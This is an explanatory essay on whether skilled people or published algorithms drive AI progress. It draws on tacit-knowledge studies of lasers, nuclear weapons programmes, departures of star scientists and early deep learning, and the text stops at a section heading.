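# Do People or Algorithms Drive AI Progress? Tacit Knowledge and the Evidence for a People-Driven View of Research

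## What the people-driven view claims and how it can be tested

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on ideas, computing power, data and skilled researchers, and people in the field disagree about which is scarcest. Some researchers, founders and officials hold the people-driven view, which is that AI research advances mainly through the skill and concentration of particular people rather than through published algorithms. If they are right, a government or company that wants to lead in AI should care about where skilled people work at least as much as about who owns the chips.

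Researchers have published most of the basic methods behind today's language models, the systems that produce text and computer code. In 2017, for example, a team at Google described the transformer, the network design that nearly all of these models share. Yet only a handful of companies work at the frontier, meaning they build the most capable models of their day. The case for the people-driven view starts with the need to explain why there are so few. If the methods are public, something else must be scarce, perhaps skill or money for chips.

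Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, took the people-driven view in a July 2024 interview, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked whether competitors would quickly copy a network design that DeepSeek had just made public, he replied that closed technology gives only temporary protection, and that the company's lasting advantage lay in its team, whose members "accumulate know-how" as they work. He added that technology has no secrets, but copying it takes time and money. Two years later he seemed to emphasize resources instead. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relays an account in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that he told investors computing power was the biggest constraint, and that the main gap with the United States was in resources rather than technical know-how. Both statements can be true, because a team's know-how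 can protect a laboratory from imitators even while a shortage of computing power slows its progress.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it text in small pieces called tokens (each a short word or part of a word), have it predict the next token, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this process, starting with random parameters and ending with a working model. For the most advanced models, a run can occupy thousands of chips for months.

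Here, "algorithm" covers the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the methods for selecting and ordering the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Engineers commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The data determine what the model can learn. A model trained on little chemistry text will be poor at chemistry however many chips are used to train it, and repeating the same text improves the model less each time.

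These ingredients can partly substitute for one another. Better algorithms or cleaner data raise compute efficiency, which is how well a model performs for a given amount of training compute. In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice the computing power of the best international work because of weaker network design and training, and twice as much again because it got less out of its data. By these rough guesses, a laboratory with four times the hardware could make up for its lack of knowledge.

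Before committing to a long training run, a team also uses compute to test many variations on small models, and most of these variations fail. Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses for these trials rather than for its final training run. Somebody has to choose which trials to run, and much of the argument over the people-driven view is about how they choose.

### Knowledge that stays off the page

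Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the name tacit knowledge to what experts know but cannot put on paper. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's stock example was a cyclist, who may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well (*Tacit Knowing*, 1962). He thought the same was true of medicine, where students can read a list of symptoms in a textbook but have to learn at the bedside what they look like in a patient.

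Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to describe them fully, because pupils use their own intelligent effort to close the gap that instructions always leave. A pupil who closes it, he said, has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. He granted that a scientist with a camera might work out some of the movements that keep a cyclist upright, but the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone had done so. Tacit knowledge, then, is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. There was a good deal of later disagreement about whether it can be put into words.

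The counterpart of tacit knowledge is codified knowledge, which is written down in papers, code or manuals complete enough for a stranger to use, though in practice the stranger still needs some skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr as saying that no set of instructions is ever complete, because writing everything out would cost too much. His argument is about expense rather than the limits of language, which suggests that "tacit" covers more than one kind of knowledge.

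The term "tacit knowledge" covers at least three kinds of knowledge: what nobody can write down, what nobody has bothered to write down, and what a company keeps secret. They are easy to confuse because they look the same to a newcomer, who reads the paper, tries the method and fails, then succeeds after a week beside people who know how to do it. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades observing physicists at work, admits that he mixed them up himself. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he groups secrets and unmentioned details as "relational" tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason", and concedes that much of what the laser builders in his first study knew was of this kind. He divides the rest into bodily skills and understanding that people absorb from a community. He thinks only the communal kind cannot be made explicit, as far as anyone can foresee.

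Unmentioned details deserve more attention than they usually get, because researchers can leave them out without meaning to hide anything. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) explains that a difficult new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter. The expert does not realise that a visitor needs to be told about one of them, and the visitor does not know to ask. Sometimes the experiment works because of a habit that the visitor picks up from the expert without either of them noticing. *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, points out that articles also almost never record what did not work, so knowledge of dead ends stays with the group and is partly lost when a postdoctoral researcher leaves or a technician retires. Unrecorded failures may be a large category in AI, since every dead end takes chip time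 to find.

Bodily skills matter much less in AI research than in a physics laboratory. AI researchers work at a keyboard, and their main product, code, is already written down. If some AI knowledge cannot be put into words, it is most likely to be found in research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running before their results are known. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. His claim covers all of science, so it does not measure how much taste is worth in AI or how many people have it.

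Each kind of knowledge spreads differently. A secret gets out when an employee talks or changes jobs, and an undocumented detail gets out when someone writes it down. Taste, if it cannot be written down, passes only between people who work together, and Ide observes that the expert's time then becomes the bottleneck. These kinds of knowledge can be hard to tell apart. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) concentrates on secrets and similar cases because they expose the ambiguity between tacit and explicit knowledge, though Collins considers such cases theoretically minor. An engineer who leaves a setting out of a paper may have forgotten it, thought it obvious, or wanted to keep it from competitors, and she may not be sure which. "Know-how" is the better word for everything a working team knows about getting results, whether tacit, merely unwritten or kept secret.

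### Three claims and four rivals

People who hold the people-driven view usually make three claims. They think that publications do not pass on know-how, that a few people contribute far more than the rest, and that a shortage of capable people limits progress more than a shortage of compute or data does. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Know-how could be hard to pass on in writing even if a laboratory had no stars, for example if its two hundred engineers each held a small and roughly equal share of it. Or a few people might produce nearly all the important ideas, but the ideas might be so simple that every competitor could use them within a month of reading them. Those people would then matter a great deal to progress, but their employer would gain almost no advantage over its rivals. DeepSeek's history shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart.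 According to Liang, its attention design, which cut memory use to between 5 and 13 per cent of what the common design needed, began with one young researcher's personal interest. A team then spent months getting it to work. Liang also told ChinaTalk's original interviewer that his company had no wizards and was staffed mostly by recent graduates and doctoral students.

The claim about what limits progress is about whether a laboratory would move faster with ten more excellent researchers or with the same money spent on chips. The answer depends on what the laboratory already has. Extra researchers add little if they have to wait for hardware, and a laboratory that chooses its experiments badly gains little from more chips.

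Talent and compute may not be separable inputs. According to the version of Liang's 2026 remarks in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, an order of magnitude below the leading American level, and the talent gap itself exists because a smaller stock of chips allows fewer experiments. If that is right, compute is partly what makes researchers good. Huxiu warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Bloomberg (2026) had not verified it either, though Li and Wen (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that institutions which invested in DeepSeek vouched for its content. Liang was also speaking to investors, and a founder has reason to stress to them a shortage that their money can fix.

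The people-driven view competes with four others, including the compute, data and shared-methods views. The compute view holds that whoever can afford the most operations gets the best model, and that skilled people go where the hardware is. The data view holds that models differ mainly because some makers have better text, human feedback or practice problems. The shared-methods view holds that progress comes from a common pool of methods, because everyone reads the same papers, and that if one researcher had not found an idea, another would have found it within the year.

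The organisational view is the closest rival to the people-driven view and the hardest to distinguish from it. On this view, the skill lies in tools, internal code, testing habits and ways of dividing work, which remain when any individual leaves. Liang's 2024 answer fits this fairly well, since the protection he described was a team that forms "an organization and culture capable of innovation". Collins also leans this way, because he is interested in what groups know and says he is not interested in individual creativity.

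### Five tests

Suppose a laboratory called Alder publishes a paper on a new training method. Another laboratory, Birch, reads it, rents the same number and type of chips for the same number of weeks, and trains a model that is clearly worse. Compute for the final run does not explain the gap, but many other things could, including the two years of trials that Alder ran beforehand.

One test is whether outsiders can rebuild the result from the paper. If Birch and several other competent groups all fail, and then succeed once an Alder engineer has spent a week with them, the paper did not convey all of the know-how. But a failed attempt can have many causes, which weakens the test. Collins describes a group at Moscow State University that reported a quality factor of up to 400 million for sapphire, a measure of how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. For about twenty years nobody in the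 West got above roughly 50 million, and Western physicists could not tell whether the Russians had better technique, better crystals or a wrong number. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after exchanges of visits, and soon got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which ruled out the idea that the Russian crystals were special. The AI equivalent of switching to American sapphire would be to have Alder's engineer coach Birch using only Birch's data. Even then, success would not show whether the engineer had supplied know-how that Alder kept secret or know-how that is hard to put into words, because a week's visit can convey both.

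A stricter test is to see what happens when people leave. If Alder's five most senior researchers all stopped work at once and its next models fell behind, that would suggest the five contributed something that their papers and code did not replace. If nothing changed, either the rest of the organisation had the knowledge it needed or the five were ordinary. But people seldom leave at random. They resign from laboratories already in difficulty, or because they have lost an argument about direction, and in those cases the departure is a symptom of the decline it seems to cause. Researchers therefore look for departures that have nothing to do with the work, such as sudden deaths. Even then, the effect may take years to appear if the people lost had already trained many colleagues.

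A third kind of evidence comes from people moving between laboratories. If the Alder engineer takes a job at Birch and Birch's next model closes most of the gap, she probably brought her know-how with her. But she may have chosen Birch because it had just bought more chips, in which case its next model would have improved without her. The best studies therefore use moves that people did not choose. Ide cites work by Emanuel and colleagues on a large American firm whose offices closed and later reopened under a return-to-office order. Younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they shared a site with experienced ones. This is good evidence that younger engineers learn from working near experienced colleagues, but it comes from software engineers at one company and does not directly show whether a handful of AI researchers are irreplaceable.

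Salaries are another source of evidence, but they are hard to interpret. If Birch offers the Alder engineer fifty times an ordinary salary, its managers evidently believe that she is worth it. Their belief is informed, but it could be wrong. They may also be paying for Alder's secrets, or to keep her from joining a third competitor. High pay is also compatible with the compute view. When a laboratory spends a billion dollars on a training run, an engineer whose judgement saves 5 per cent of it is worth 50 million dollars because the chips are so expensive. Low pay, in turn, doesn't show that expertise matters little. In Ide's economic model, a junior worker considers both her current wage and the discounted value of what she will earn later as an expert, so she accepts less money to work beside the best people. Alder's junior salaries might be modest because its senior staff know so much.

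The remaining test is statistical. An analyst collects many models from many companies and divides the performance of each into parts:

performance = contribution of training compute + progress shared by all developers up to the release date + developer effect + remainder specific to the model

The developer effect is the part of a model's performance attributed to the company that made it, after accounting for compute and release date. If Alder's models keep beating others with the same compute and release date, its developer effect is positive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that such effects exist, although scale matters more at the frontier. The developer effect is a flawed measure of people's contribution because it is a residual that combines the effects of better data, internal tools, secrets and good management. It also doesn't show whether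 five researchers or five hundred produced the advantage.

The division can also hide what people contribute. Suppose investors gave Alder its chips because of who worked there. The analyst would then attribute the resulting advantage to compute, even though it began with the staff. Or suppose an Alder researcher invents a method that every laboratory adopts within months. All their models would improve together, so the analyst would count her contribution as shared progress.

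## What earlier sciences show about skilled people, 1958 to 2019

Sociologists and economists tried several of these tests on lasers, atomic bombs, mathematics, medicine and biotechnology long before anyone applied them to AI. Their findings provide much of the support for the people-driven view, though some count against it.

The idea of tacit knowledge had a political purpose from the start. Polanyi published *Personal Knowledge* in 1958, and Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* traces Polanyi's interest in the subject to a fear that states would take over the planning of science. If only working researchers could hold the most important knowledge, scientists had a good argument for running their own affairs. This political motive is a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake, such as Collins, who supplied an early and much-discussed case. Collins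 had not heard the term when he wrote his paper, and added it after a referee pointed him to Polanyi.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half of that. The difficulty was making electricity spread evenly through dense gas instead of arcing across it. The Canadians used very short pulses and sent them across the tube rather than along it, hence the name "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser. It was cheap, needing perhaps £500 to £2,000 of equipment, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

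Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the technique from Canada into Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. Three separate searches found none that he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because success was easy to recognise by whether it fired.

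Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins counted twelve links through which the technique spread, four of which involved someone moving for a long stay. Two of the people he spoke to said they had tried to learn from somebody who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

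Written instructions were not enough, partly because the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be extremely precise. A group that took this seriously was unable to make them. Another British laboratory made electrodes that worked well by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did equally well with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

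In other cases a detail that nobody had mentioned turned out to be essential. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* interview. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A builder with only the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working.

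Competition also kept scientists from sharing much of what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists said they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which keeps secrets well when visitors don't know what to ask. Small laboratories worried that larger ones would pick up their ideas and overtake them. Collins estimated that the group that struggled with its electrodes could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to another British team.

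All of that could have been written down, as could the length of the wire, so the study is better evidence of what the papers left out than of what no paper could contain. Collins also acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case. The field was new, so nobody had learned its techniques as a student, and the work was experimental, so skill showed up in objects he could see. Surveys had suggested that theorists get little of their information informally, although Collins doubted that people always notice where they learn things.

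Later articles were more complete. One gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group set out to follow it. They first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. By then two Canadian firms were manufacturing the laser, and a British laboratory bought one after its own attempt to build it had failed.

Dennis describes the same pattern in two other techniques. In the 1930s, laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his group at Berkeley had published many papers on it. PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Now laboratories buy a machine for PCR, and users only need to learn to operate it. A technique can depend on particular people when it is new but not later,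 so when someone studies it affects what they find.

### Whether know-how can disappear

If some knowledge exists only in people, a society could lose it when those people retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original invention, even if they had the documents.

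Their evidence begins with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. MacKenzie's expanded account of the argument in *Knowing Machines* shows how badly leading physicists underestimated the job. In May 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physics was mostly in place early on, but many people were needed for practical work such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and learning to shape plutonium, a metal nobody had worked with before.

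The two sociologists also interviewed American weapons designers, who by the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest machines in the world. The designers still relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried and failed to write everything down in a classified textbook.

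This testimony should be discounted somewhat, because many designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and it suited them to say that only testing kept their judgement sharp. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, and reply that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement.

Later national bomb programmes offer a check that does not depend on testimony. If written knowledge were enough, a country with good documents should have built a bomb much faster than the United States did. The dates below are from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

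| Programme | Work began | First test | Help from earlier weapon designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A diagram and detailed description of the American bomb, supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
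| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some useful data that Soviet advisers left behind, but no one with practical experience |

Every later programme took longer than the first, although the later teams knew a bomb was possible. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the experimental work. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

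The British and Soviet rows fit poorly with the simplest version of the argument. Britain had experienced people, including Fuchs himself, but took a year longer than the Soviet Union did with his papers. Britain also spent less on making plutonium, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, which could explain the delay. But similar factors could explain why every programme was slow, because each country had to build an industry to produce the explosive material as well as design the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates cannot measure how hard the design work was.

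The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, comes closer to a fair test. It could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two devices, in 1953, failed badly, and one did not knock down the tower it stood on. Dennis takes this as a sign of missing skill, but Livermore had also deliberately chosen a new material for the core, which may have been a poor idea. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong form of their view. They also concede that moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb seems to need less tacit knowledge. Three of the four countries that made that step after the United States did so faster than it had.

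From the mid-1970s, Iraq acquired much of the equipment for a bomb, including computer programs, furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras, and it searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991 it had at least five bomb designs but had finished none of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to its shortage of skilled staff. That was not its only problem, since an Israeli air raid had put its reactor out of use in 1981.

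Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper: a programme without it fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer. That seems a fair reading of the national histories. The histories don't show whether know-how would vanish after a long pause, because they cover countries learning to build weapons, not forgetting how. Researchers on disarmament still take the possibility seriously. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The knowledge that a bomb can work would certainly survive. After Hiroshima everyone had that knowledge, and Stalin turned a modest research project into an all-out effort within the year.

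### Departments that lost their scientists

Case studies like these cannot measure how much one good researcher helps the people around her. Economists have tried to measure this by studying events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their work.

In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that forced political opponents and people with at least one Jewish grandparent out of public posts, including those at universities. Between 13 and 18 per cent of university researchers lost their jobs in 1933 and 1934, according to Onozuka (2012), a Japanese review of one of the studies of these dismissals. Some departments lost more than half their scholars, while others at the same university lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many people with departments that lost few. Colleagues had mostly not known who had a Jewish grandparent, so the dismissed researchers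 had probably worked under the same conditions as everyone else until then.

Doctoral students suffered a great deal. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed mathematics students and measured their professors' quality by how often other researchers cited the professors' work. When a department's professors were better by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to eventually become full professors.

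The results for established professors were different. Waldinger used records from 1925 to 1938 to study professors of physics, chemistry and mathematics who kept their posts, and found no sign that the quality or number of their department colleagues affected their productivity, even when those colleagues were very distinguished. An early version of the study, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, reported that professors did better work when they had high-quality co-authors, who did not have to be in the same building. That version attributed the contrast with students to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their own university.

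This result counts against the view that talented people make everyone near them better, but it concerns a particular kind of work. A mathematics professor in 1930 could do most of his research alone, so it is not surprising that his work did not suffer when a colleague left. Researchers who share equipment, data and a common product are more likely to affect one another's work.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, then compared the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. He measured the building losses using detailed records of Allied bomb damage to German and Austrian universities, according to Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific citations. When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and stayed lower in the long run. When it lost 10 per cent of its buildings, output fell by 0.05 standard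 deviations and later recovered. Waldinger found that output fell much more when the government had dismissed star scientists, which he attributed to their importance in attracting other successful researchers.

Professors did no worse after their colleagues left, yet departments that lost people declined and did not recover. This may be because a department that loses people also loses the papers they would have written. Its output then falls even if everyone who remains is as productive as before, and it stays down if the department cannot hire equally good replacements. On this account, good researchers were valuable to their departments for their own work and for the people they helped recruit, and they need not have passed their skill on to colleagues.

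Most of the dismissed scientists moved abroad soon afterwards, so universities elsewhere gained part of what German universities lost. This transfer matters to a government competing with other countries, but it matters much less for how fast science as a whole advances, unless the scientists did better or worse work after moving.

### Stars who died and stars who founded firms

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their deaths removed them from science everywhere, not just in one country. The economists compared these stars' co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After a star died, the co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and they did not catch up later.

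Co-authors whose research topics were close to the star's lost more output, while working in the same place made less difference. This fits Waldinger's null result for department colleagues and suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. A permanent fall of 5 to 8 per cent is substantial when spread over all of a star's co-authors, but they still did more than nine-tenths of the work they would otherwise have done.

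In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied what happened to the fields of 452 stars who died early, again using similar stars who lived as a comparison. Collaborators published less in the field after a death, consistent with the earlier paper. People who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more on average. The newcomers' papers drew on a different literature and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

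So the loss of a leading scientist hurt her collaborators and, judging by those citations, seems to have helped her field move in new directions. The authors think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a star in her own field while she is alive. Outright obstruction does not explain much of this, because few of the stars were sitting on grant committees or editing the main journals when they died. However, outsiders did enter less often where the star's surviving collaborators held such positions.

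This is the most serious evidence against treating star scientists' output as a simple addition to progress. A star produces good work, but she also draws good people to her questions and away from other people's. However, all of these stars had already had long and successful careers, so the study cannot show that their fields would have been better off without them from the beginning.

Biotechnology provides the evidence closest to the commercial rivalry in AI. In *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998), Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied why new firms appeared where and when they did between 1976 and 1989. They defined a star as someone who, by 1990, had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or published at least 20 articles reporting them. The 327 people worldwide who qualified made up less than 1 per cent of the authors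 in the main database of genetic sequences but had written about 17 per cent of the articles.

The number of star scientists publishing in an American region strongly predicted how many biotechnology firms started there, even after the analysts accounted for local universities and venture capital. Zucker, Darby and Brewer's explanation is that gene splicing was powerful and new, and few people outside the leading laboratories could do it well, so a firm that wanted to use it needed one of those people. They expected the advantage to shrink as the knowledge spread, and the history of PCR suggests the same.

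Nobody assigned the stars to regions at random, however. A scientist might move to the San Francisco area because investors and firms were already gathering there, and a region with many stars also has many good researchers who just miss the definition of a star. The study shows that firms and leading scientists appeared together. It is weaker evidence that the scientists caused the firms to form, and it doesn't show whether the same firms would have started elsewhere, or a little later, without them.

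### Would somebody else have found it?

That last doubt has a long history. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection and presented it together in 1858. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the argument in 1961 with 264 cases he had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. He thought such cases were the normal pattern in science. He argued that even a discovery credited to one person has often had a rival who stopped work on seeing the announcement.

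If this is right, no single scientist is essential to a discovery, because it was already within reach of anyone who knew the field. Merton still thought talent mattered. Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took many other scientists together to find what he had found. On Merton's account, a great scientist is someone whose discoveries would otherwise have been made by many different people.

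The lists include only discoveries that were made more than once, so they cannot show what share of all discoveries would have happened anyway. They also depend on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. Collins's laser illustrates both points. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the advanced version, but neither seems to have thought of the simpler version, which in retrospect was a very easy idea. A historian who counted "the TEA laser" as one invention would call it inevitable, while one who counted the two designs separately would say that only the advanced one was.

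Simultaneous discovery is also compatible with much of the people-driven view. It suggests that discoveries do not depend on one particular person, but somebody must still be skilled enough to reach the ideas and make them work. Darwin and Wallace, for example, were both exceptional naturalists. However, simultaneous discovery does undermine the claim that a single researcher's departure can hold back a whole field for long.

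### From the workbench to code

Two lasers built to the same drawing can differ in ways that nobody notices. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same problem in weapons plants, where batches of material varied and production staff had to fill gaps in the specifications. A copy of a computer program, however, is identical to the original. They point out that copying a program is much easier than writing it, whereas people who need a skill must build it up again or learn it from somebody who has it.

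A laboratory that releases a model's code and trained parameters is doing roughly what the Canadians would have done by sending a working laser to everyone who asked. Collins's findings should therefore have little bearing on how hard it is to use such a model. They should apply better to a group that has only a paper and wants to train its own model, particularly if the paper leaves out the data, the code or the failed attempts. Many settings of a training run could, like the length of wire in the laser, matter and go unmentioned.

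Having the code does not remove the need for judgement, though. The American weapons designers wrote their own programs and still depended on a few dozen experienced people, because they could not calculate everything and could afford only a limited number of full tests. Large training runs are also expensive and few. If the comparison holds, experience should matter most in decisions about the largest runs, where a team cannot try every option. Having been taught should help less where trials are small and cheap, because outsiders can learn from their own mistakes.

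The result on doctoral students is one of the more likely to hold in AI research, because beginners in any field need help choosing problems and recognising when they are stuck, and they cannot get that help by copying a program. The lack of any effect on established professors is a weaker guide to AI. Members of an AI team typically work on a single model with shared code and chips, which makes them more like the staff of Los Alamos than like mathematics professors in separate offices.

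Waldinger's comparison of scientists with buildings probably applies least to AI, and it does not show that people matter four times as much as chips. Ten per cent of a department's staff and ten per cent of its buildings do not cost the same. Many scholars could also keep working under a damaged roof, whereas an AI researcher who loses access to chips cannot train anything large. In a summary for an LSE blog, Waldinger gave a similar warning that it is not clear how far his findings apply today, because recent science depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

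The evidence from the deaths of star scientists is harder to apply to AI. In the life sciences, outsiders had to get past an established view of which questions mattered. Stars may be less of an obstacle in AI, because a researcher with an unpopular idea can put code online or start a company. But she will need computing power to test the idea at scale, and whoever provides it may well ask a star for an opinion.

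Simultaneous discovery should be common in AI if the shared-methods view is right. But the value of being first depends on how fast a field moves. A six-month lead mattered little to a British physicist who wanted a laser for another experiment. AI companies now release new models every few months, so a rival that needs six months to find the same idea may be a generation behind by then.

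## Deep learning as a craft, 2012 to 2020

In the 2010s deep learning spread from a few university groups to the whole technology industry, and newcomers had much the same trouble as the physicists who tried to copy a laser from its published description. Deep learning means training neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units. The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams described the method in a well-known 1986 paper, so anyone could have read about it decades before it became valuable.

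### About fifty experts

Most researchers had given up on neural networks after a 1969 book proved that the simplest ones could do very little. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) describes Hinton, at the University of Toronto, as one of a few holdouts. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. The network won with an error rate of about 15 per cent, according to the slides of *The State of Deep Learning in 2014*. The method had needed 26 years of growth in computing power to reach that result, so the win depended on better hardware as well as the holdouts' patience.

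The three men had formed a company that year, and the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced its sale in March 2013. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, places the bidding in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. A weaker source, a blog post by the company 3M, names the bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind and gives the winning offer as $44 million. The firm was a few months old, and Google bought it mainly to hire its founders.

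The often-repeated claim that the world had only about fifty experts in deep learning goes back to an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher at the University of Montreal, in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). Bengio estimated that many of the fifty were still graduate students and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind, a London start-up that had not yet released a product. Google had just bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $400 million, and Bengio thought these experts were the main reason for the purchase.

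Bengio's figure was an insider's estimate, and it depends on who counts as an expert. In the same article, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, guessed that his company employed between 5 and 50 per cent of the leading experts in the wider field of machine learning. Four years later, Axios' *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* (2018) reported a count by the start-up Diffbot of more than 720,000 people with AI skills. Bengio's figure and Diffbot's count measure such different things that they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

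Norvig also said that Google had recruited Hinton by offering to let him run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. Skilled people were scarce, but access to computers helped attract them.

### What practitioners had to know

Training a network took more than knowing how backpropagation worked. Someone first had to set the random starting values of the parameters, a step called initialisation. If these values are too large, the numbers passing through the network grow at every layer until they are useless, and if they are too small, the numbers shrink towards zero and the early layers hardly learn. The right size depends on the number of layers and their width.

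The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, causes similar trouble. A high rate can make the error fluctuate or grow out of control, and a low one wastes computer time. Engineers therefore often start high and lower the rate on a schedule, which they choose largely by trial and error. They also use normalisation, rescaling the inputs or the values inside the network to average zero and vary by a standard amount.

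The hardest part was probably debugging. Mistakes in ordinary software often cause a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but a network with a mistake in its code may still learn, just less well than it should. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk, and each attempt ends when it falls or when time runs out. A robot that has fallen can earn no more reward, but one still on its feet when time runs out would have earned more. If the program treats both endings as falls, the network learns that walking well at the time limit is worth nothing, and no error message appears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two endings the most consequential implementation detail in its field.

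A mistake like this takes a sentence to explain once somebody has found it. It is harder to teach on paper how to decide what to check first when a run has gone wrong and there are thirty possible causes. An experienced colleague could save a beginner weeks by helping with that decision.

### The alchemy dispute

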